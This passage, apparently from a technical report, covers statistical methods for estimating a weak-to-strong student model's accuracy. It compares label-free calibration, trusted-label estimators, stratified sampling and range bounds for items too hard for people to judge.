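| Llama-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 25.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 16.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 13.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
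| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 16.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 11.1 |

No label-free method is reliably the best. Kong and colleagues attribute their weaker results on Llama to its pretrained version, which had low confidence on unusually many items and so gave less information. The plain average matched or beat the projection in five of the six rows, but it has no guarantee and needs the pretrained model for every new item. A reference that gave every option the same probability, which is calibrated but uninformative, reduced the ECE on MMLU-Redux by less than 2 points, so the reference must be informative about the task as well as calibrated.

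Using only the pretrained model's probability for the tuned model's answer, as BaseCal does, worked poorly in these tests. It barely changed the ECE for Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux and raised it from 16.9 to 24.6 points for Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA. Tan and colleagues had found large improvements on MMLU with other models. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues let the chat models reason before answering but took the pretrained models' answers directly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that confidence from pretrained models did badly for five Qwen3 reasoning models, and worse on every dataset than measuring how often a model repeats its own answer.

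These studies tested chat and reasoning models, not students trained on weak labels. For a student, the pretrained model's probability has the same weakness as the supervisor's support. That probability is correct on average only if the student's answers contain no information that the pretrained model lacked. Training raised the accuracy of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' largest student by 6.6 points. If the model had been perfectly calibrated before training, matching its average confidence to that earlier level would have made AC 6.6 points too low. That error may be tolerable, and it is much smaller than some in the previous sections.

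Checking whether the pretrained model is calibrated on the task is harder, because nobody can do it with unlabelled items alone. A few true labels can help. In eight of nine settings, Kong and colleagues needed fewer than 200 labels on average to confirm that the pretrained model was better calibrated than its chat version.

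## Anchoring the estimate with a small set of trusted labels

The corrections in the previous section all used an assumption in place of true labels. A developer who can get a few hundred trusted labels, for example by paying experts to check answers, can drop most of those assumptions. These labels are expensive, so the developer needs to know how many to get and which items to label.

### Plain counting

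The simplest method is to draw n items at random from the batch, get trusted labels for them and count how many the student got right. If its accuracy is A, the standard error of that share is √(A(1 − A)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. An interval of plus or minus w therefore needs

n = 1.96² · A(1 − A) / w²

If the student's accuracy is 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 62 labels, to within 5 points takes 246, and to within 2 points takes about 1,540. If the estimate only needs to cover a batch of 1,000 items, getting within 5 points takes about 200 labels, because the labelled items are no longer uncertain.

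These figures are valid regardless of the student's training method. Copied mistakes and confidence losses made the label-free estimates wrong by 20 points or more in earlier examples, but they don't bias a count of right answers. The count requires only that the labels are correct, the items are a random sample of the ones in question, and the student did not train on those items.

Choosing between two students takes more precision, since the whole gain from ideal early stopping on SciQ was just under 3 points. But in a two-way task, exactly one of two students is right whenever they disagree, so the developer can use every label on disagreements. If two students disagree on 15% of items and the first is right on two-thirds of those, the first is 5 points more accurate. Labeling 246 random items would estimate that difference with a margin of error of 4.8 points, and labeling 246 randomly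 chosen disagreements would reduce the margin to 1.8 points. However, labels on disagreements alone would not measure either student's accuracy.

### Adding the student's confidence

The developer also has the student's confidence on every unlabelled item, at no extra cost. The corrected estimate combines the two:

estimate = AC_U + average of (correct − confidence) over the trusted items

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average on the right-hand side is A_R − AC_R, so this is the DoC formula again. Because the trusted items are a random sample of the new ones, the student is equally overconfident on both, apart from sampling noise.

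Suppose a confidence loss has pushed a student's AC to 0.91 while its accuracy is 0.80. On a random trusted sample, AC will on average exceed accuracy by the same 11 points, and subtracting that excess from 0.91 gives 0.80. The subtraction works equally well if the student is calibrated to the weak labels or not calibrated to anything. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) calls this the difference estimator, a name from survey statistics, and shows that it is unbiased regardless of the quality of the confidences. It is also the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods for combining a few true labels with many model predictions.

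The student's confidences help correct for a trusted sample that happens to be easier or harder than the whole batch. Suppose the student's accuracy on the trusted items is 0.80, and its average confidence is 0.92 on those items but 0.90 on the whole batch. The sample probably contains slightly too many easy items, so subtracting the 0.02 difference gives a corrected accuracy estimate of 0.78.

To see how much this helps, write Z for correct (1 or 0) and C for confidence. If the batch is much larger than the trusted sample, AC_U is practically a fixed number, and the variance of the estimate is Var(Z − C)/n, where

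Var(Z − C) = Var(Z) + Var(C) − 2·Cov(Z, C)

Plain counting has a variance of Var(Z)/n. If the student is calibrated to the truth, Cov(Z, C) equals Var(C), so the variance falls to (Var(Z) − Var(C))/n.

The ten reference confidences from the earlier worked example range from 0.95 down to 0.52, with a mean of 0.727. If they were calibrated, Var(Z) would be 0.727 × 0.273, or about 0.198. Subtracting Var(C), about 0.020, leaves 0.179. The correction would therefore reduce the number of labels needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 points from 305 to 275, or by about a tenth.

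That saving is modest, and it is limited in two-class tasks because confidence can't go below 0.5. Even a calibrated student that was certain of half its answers and guessed the rest would reduce the number of labels needed by only a third. Savings can be larger when there are more classes and the confidences are good. In image classification tests by Fogliato and colleagues, the best designs needed about a tenth as many labels as plain counting on one dataset, but no fewer on another.

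### When confidence adds noise

The correction removes bias from any student's confidence, but it reduces noise only if confidence follows correctness closely enough. By the variance formula, the corrected estimate is noisier than plain counting when Cov(Z, C) is less than half of Var(C). Roughly, this happens when accuracy rises by less than half a point for each point of confidence.

The table gives the variance per label for five invented students. The first three are the same student with its confidences unchanged, sharpened at T = 0.5, and sharpened until they all equal 1. The last column uses a weight explained below.

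| Student | Plain counting | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Sharpened at T = 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.180 |
| Every confidence is 1 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Confidence 0.95 on 80% of items and 0.80 on 20%, right on 80% of each | 0.160 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Confidence 0.99 on half and 0.60 on half, right on 80% and 70% | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.185 |

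Uniform sharpening does little harm. At worst, the confidences don't improve the estimate. The fourth student, from the section on confidence losses, had confidence that showed only whether it agreed with its supervisor, and the correction adds a little noise to its estimate. The last student's confidence varies by 39 points while its accuracy varies by 10, and the correction makes the estimate about a tenth noisier than it would be if we ignored confidence.

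Fogliato and colleagues saw both outcomes in practice. With a model's raw confidences, the corrected estimate beat plain counting on many tasks but was substantially worse on some. With recalibrated confidences, it was never worse. However, they recalibrated using the labels of half of each dataset, and a developer with 200 labels would not have that many.

A cheaper safeguard is to put a weight λ on the confidence term:

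estimate = A_R + λ(AC_U − AC_R)

The estimator reduces to plain counting at λ = 0 and applies the full correction at λ = 1. It is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The variance is lowest at λ = Cov(Z, C)/Var(C), where it equals Var(Z)·(1 − ρ²), with ρ the correlation between confidence and correctness. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates this weight from the trusted labels, with a small adjustment for the size of the unlabelled batch. For the last student in the table, the weight is about 0.26, and the variance is slightly lower than with plain counting.

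Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the weighted estimate as essentially never worse than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples, because a weight estimated from few labels is noisy. If confidence and correctness are both normally distributed, the weighted estimate beats plain counting only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. Correctness is not normally distributed, but the paper suggests this kind of threshold as a rule of thumb. The calibrated student above has a correlation of 0.32 and exceeds the threshold with 13 labels. The last student has a correlation of 0.12 and needs about 80 labels, for a saving of just over 1%.

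A second problem arises if the developer uses the same labels to fit the weight and to compute the estimate. The estimate is then slightly biased, and the usual formula gives an interval that is too narrow. In one test with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting removes the bias. The developer splits the labels in half, uses each half to fit the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. However, this doubles the number of labels needed to benefit, to roughly 155 for the last student. These problems are not serious with a few hundred labels and a reasonably informative student. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found in simulations that a weight fitted from as few as 20 labels gave nearly the same statistical power as the ideal weight.

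An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to show which of two methods is better. In constructed comparisons in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a biased automatic score ranked the worse of two methods higher, and correcting it with true labels restored the right order on average. But the true difference was only 0.04 percentage points, and 2,000 labels were too few to establish it in any single run. Depending on the quality of the automatic score, the correction multiplied the standard deviation by 0.80 to 1.30.

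The same formula can use other signals that don't require trusted labels in place of confidence, but whether the student matches the weak label is usually a bad choice. In a two-way task, matching the supervisor and being right differ on exactly the items where the supervisor is wrong. At full weight, the variance per trusted label is therefore (1 − W) − (G − A)², where W is the supervisor's accuracy, G is the student's accuracy, and A is how often the two agree. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student is right 80% of the time and repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes, this variance is 0.30, compared with 0.16 for plain counting. The supervisor would have to be right on about 84% of items before its labels helped at all at that weight.

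Using a stronger model as a judge does not always help either. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had language models judge one another's answers, then corrected for each judge's error rates. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than plain counting, even under ideal conditions. On a similar test with images, no pairing would have. One judge was right about 84% of the answers it checked but would still have required four times as many labels as plain counting, because it accepted too many wrong answers.

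### Choosing which items to label

Using trusted labels only where the student is least confident, which is where most reviewers expect to find mistakes, gives a biased estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a student has high confidence on 800 of 1,000 items, averaging 0.97, and is right on 85% of them. It has low confidence on the other 200 and is right on 60%, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A developer who checks only the 200 low-confidence items finds an accuracy of 60%, which is too low for the batch. If the developer trusts the student's confidence on the rest, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.90, which is too high. The labels alone are compatible with any accuracy from 12% to 92%, because nobody checked the other 800 answers.

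For a weakly supervised student, those answers most need checking, because they include the mistakes it learned from its supervisor.

The better way to use confidence is to sort the items into confidence bands, label a random sample from each, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of the batch. In the example, 100 labels from each group would give about 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.80, while the unweighted average of the same 200 labels would be 0.725. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, and the method saves labels as long as the bands differ in accuracy.

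The error of the estimate depends a good deal on how the labels are divided among the confidence bands. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using the model's stated confidence. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when they divided the labels in proportion to band size and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points. Proportional division therefore needed about a fifth fewer labels than random sampling for the same error, while 200 labels divided equally gave about the same error as 75 random ones. Equal division did worse because most of the answers were in a few large bands, which got too few labels.

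An ideal division, which also favours bands where right and wrong answers are most evenly mixed, reduced the error only to 2.4 points, and it requires knowing each band's accuracy beforehand. Fogliato and colleagues likewise recommend proportional bands as the default. They show that once the bands are fine enough, the corrected estimate adds almost nothing, because the bands already use the information in the confidences.

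Active statistical inference gives each item its own chance of being labelled, higher where the model is unsure. Each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports that on survey data, with a model whose uncertainty scores were poor, the active method gave noisier estimates than random sampling. If a confidently wrong answer in a batch of 1,000 had a 1% chance of selection, finding it would count as 100 wrong answers and move the estimate by around 10 points. Missing it would leave the estimate too high.

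Their solution mixes the active rule with uniform sampling, using more uniform sampling when the scores look unreliable. On the survey data, the mixture beat either one alone. A developer with reason to distrust the student's confidence, for example after training with a confidence loss, would do well to stay close to uniform sampling, as proportional bands already do.

### When people can judge only the easier items

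So far we have assumed that the developer can get a trusted label for any item. If people can't judge the hardest items, the trusted sample covers only the easier ones and is no longer random. More of these labels will narrow the interval around the student's accuracy on the easier items but give no information about its accuracy on the hardest ones.

ATC and DoC are more useful here than on a random sample, because they use accuracy measured on easy items to estimate accuracy on hard ones. But we should expect DoC's estimate to be too high, because the correction it takes from easy items is too small if overconfidence grows with difficulty. Psychologists have long known that people's overconfidence grows this way, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the same should hold for any judge whose confidence drops too little as accuracy falls.

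This gets worse when the student copies the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a student has a confidence of 0.95 on 90% of the easy items and 0.60 on the rest. Measured against trusted labels, it is right on 94% of the first group and 54% of the second, so its accuracy is 0.90 and its average confidence is 0.915. On the hard items, the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, and its mistakes follow rules that the student has learned. The student gives the supervisor's answer on 80% of the hard items, with a confidence of 0.95, and is right on 60% of them. On the other 20%, its confidence is 0.60, it is right 55% of the time, and it agrees with the supervisor half the time.

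| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.915 | 0.88 |
| DoC estimate | – | 0.865 |
| ATC estimate | – | 0.80 |
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The DoC estimate is 27 points too high, and the ATC estimate is 21 points too high. Both look plausible because they show a fall in accuracy, but they reflect only the part of the fall that shows up in the student's confidence. Ten thousand more labels on easy items would not change either estimate.

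The developer can measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor on the hard items, which here is 90%. If the developer also believes that the supervisor is right on about 60% of them, the limits derived earlier put the student's accuracy between 50% and 70%, which rules out both estimates. A few labels on hard items would be better evidence, even if they are expensive. If a panel of specialists labeled 50 randomly chosen hard items and the student was right on 30, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 46% to 74%.

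*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to a model's confidence on one set of mathematics problems and applied them to another. Corrections fitted on an easier set consistently improved calibration on a harder one, but those fitted on a harder set generally worsened calibration on an easier one. The paper still recommends fitting on problems of matching difficulty.

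*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a method closer to ATC, in which a threshold on a model's score determines which questions it answers. When the researchers set the threshold on easy questions and used the model's own score to define "hard", the error rate on hard questions was zero, but only because the model answered none of them. When they used a different model's score to define difficulty, some hard questions passed the threshold, and the error rate was 23% for a Qwen model, well above the target. A developer who tests ATC by treating low-confidence items as the hard ones will be falsely reassured in the same way.

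Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods learned either from labels on an easy task or from no labels. A good method would score the opinions near the middle, but every method was nearly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, though they note that its confidence losses resemble the methods they tested. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has labels for the real task.

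A developer can test how well the estimate transfers to harder items, but only within the range that people can judge. The developer first sorts the trusted items by difficulty, using a measure other than the student's confidence, such as how long reviewers took. They then fit ATC and DoC on the easier half, predict accuracy on the harder half, and compare the prediction with the labels. If ATC is 8 points too high there, it will probably be at least that far off on items too hard for anyone to judge. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that language models generalize less well as the difficulty gap between training and test items widens, and accuracy estimates may well degrade in the same way. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence than an inaccurate one, because the supervisor may make systematic mistakes only on items harder than those with trusted labels.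 ATC's errors on new subpopulations, mentioned earlier, came from models that were not trained on weak labels, so they don't reflect such mistakes.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who each know one class and can say only whether an item belongs to it. A "no" rules out that class. If the ruled-out class is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, a wrong answer from the student will match it with probability 1/(K − 1). The student's error rate is therefore K − 1 times the share of items on which it gives the ruled-out answer. With four classes and an accuracy of 80%, this method needs 3.5 times as many labels as counting correct answers against full labels to reach the same precision. With two classes, it is the same as ordinary labeling, because ruling out one class identifies the other.

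Labels on harder items are also less trustworthy. If reviewers accept a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, Choi and colleagues note, the share they accept is sA + f(1 − A), and the accuracy is

A = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewers accept 84% of a student's answers, including 95% of the right ones. The student's accuracy is 87% if they also accept 10% of the wrong ones, but 80% if they accept 40% of them. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers won't settle which is true, but having specialists thoroughly check a small set of answers could.

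### A procedure for reporting

1. Define the batch whose accuracy is in question and divide it into items that people can judge reliably and items that they can't. Do this without looking at the student's confidence.
2. Among the items people can judge, sort by confidence into a few bands and draw about 250 at random, in proportion to the size of each band. Keep them out of training, and don't use them to choose between students, because the winner's score on the labels that selected it will tend to be too high.
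3. Compute the weighted share of right answers. If the labels are already a simple random sample, use the corrected estimate with a cross-fitted weight instead.
4. Report the 95% interval, the number of labels and how the developer chose the items. Beside these, give AC, agreement with the weak labels and the training loss, including α if there was a confidence loss, so that readers can see how far confidence and accuracy differ.
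5. For the items people can't judge, buy a few random labels from specialists if that is possible at all, and report this accuracy separately with its wider interval.
6. If it isn't possible, give a range. Measure the student's agreement with its supervisor on these items, choose a plausible range for the supervisor's accuracy, and apply the limits from the section on weak labels. ATC and DoC can go beside the range as extrapolations, with their errors from the rehearsal.
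7. Give a range for the whole batch too whenever part of it rests on step 6, or when nobody knows how often the reviewers accept wrong answers. For example, suppose people can judge 70% of a batch and the student is right on 90% of that part. If its agreement with the supervisor on the rest is 0.9 and the supervisor's accuracy there is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the student is right on 40% to 80% of the rest and on 75% to 87% of the batch, before allowing for sampling error. With no usable guess about the supervisor, the range is 63% to 93%.
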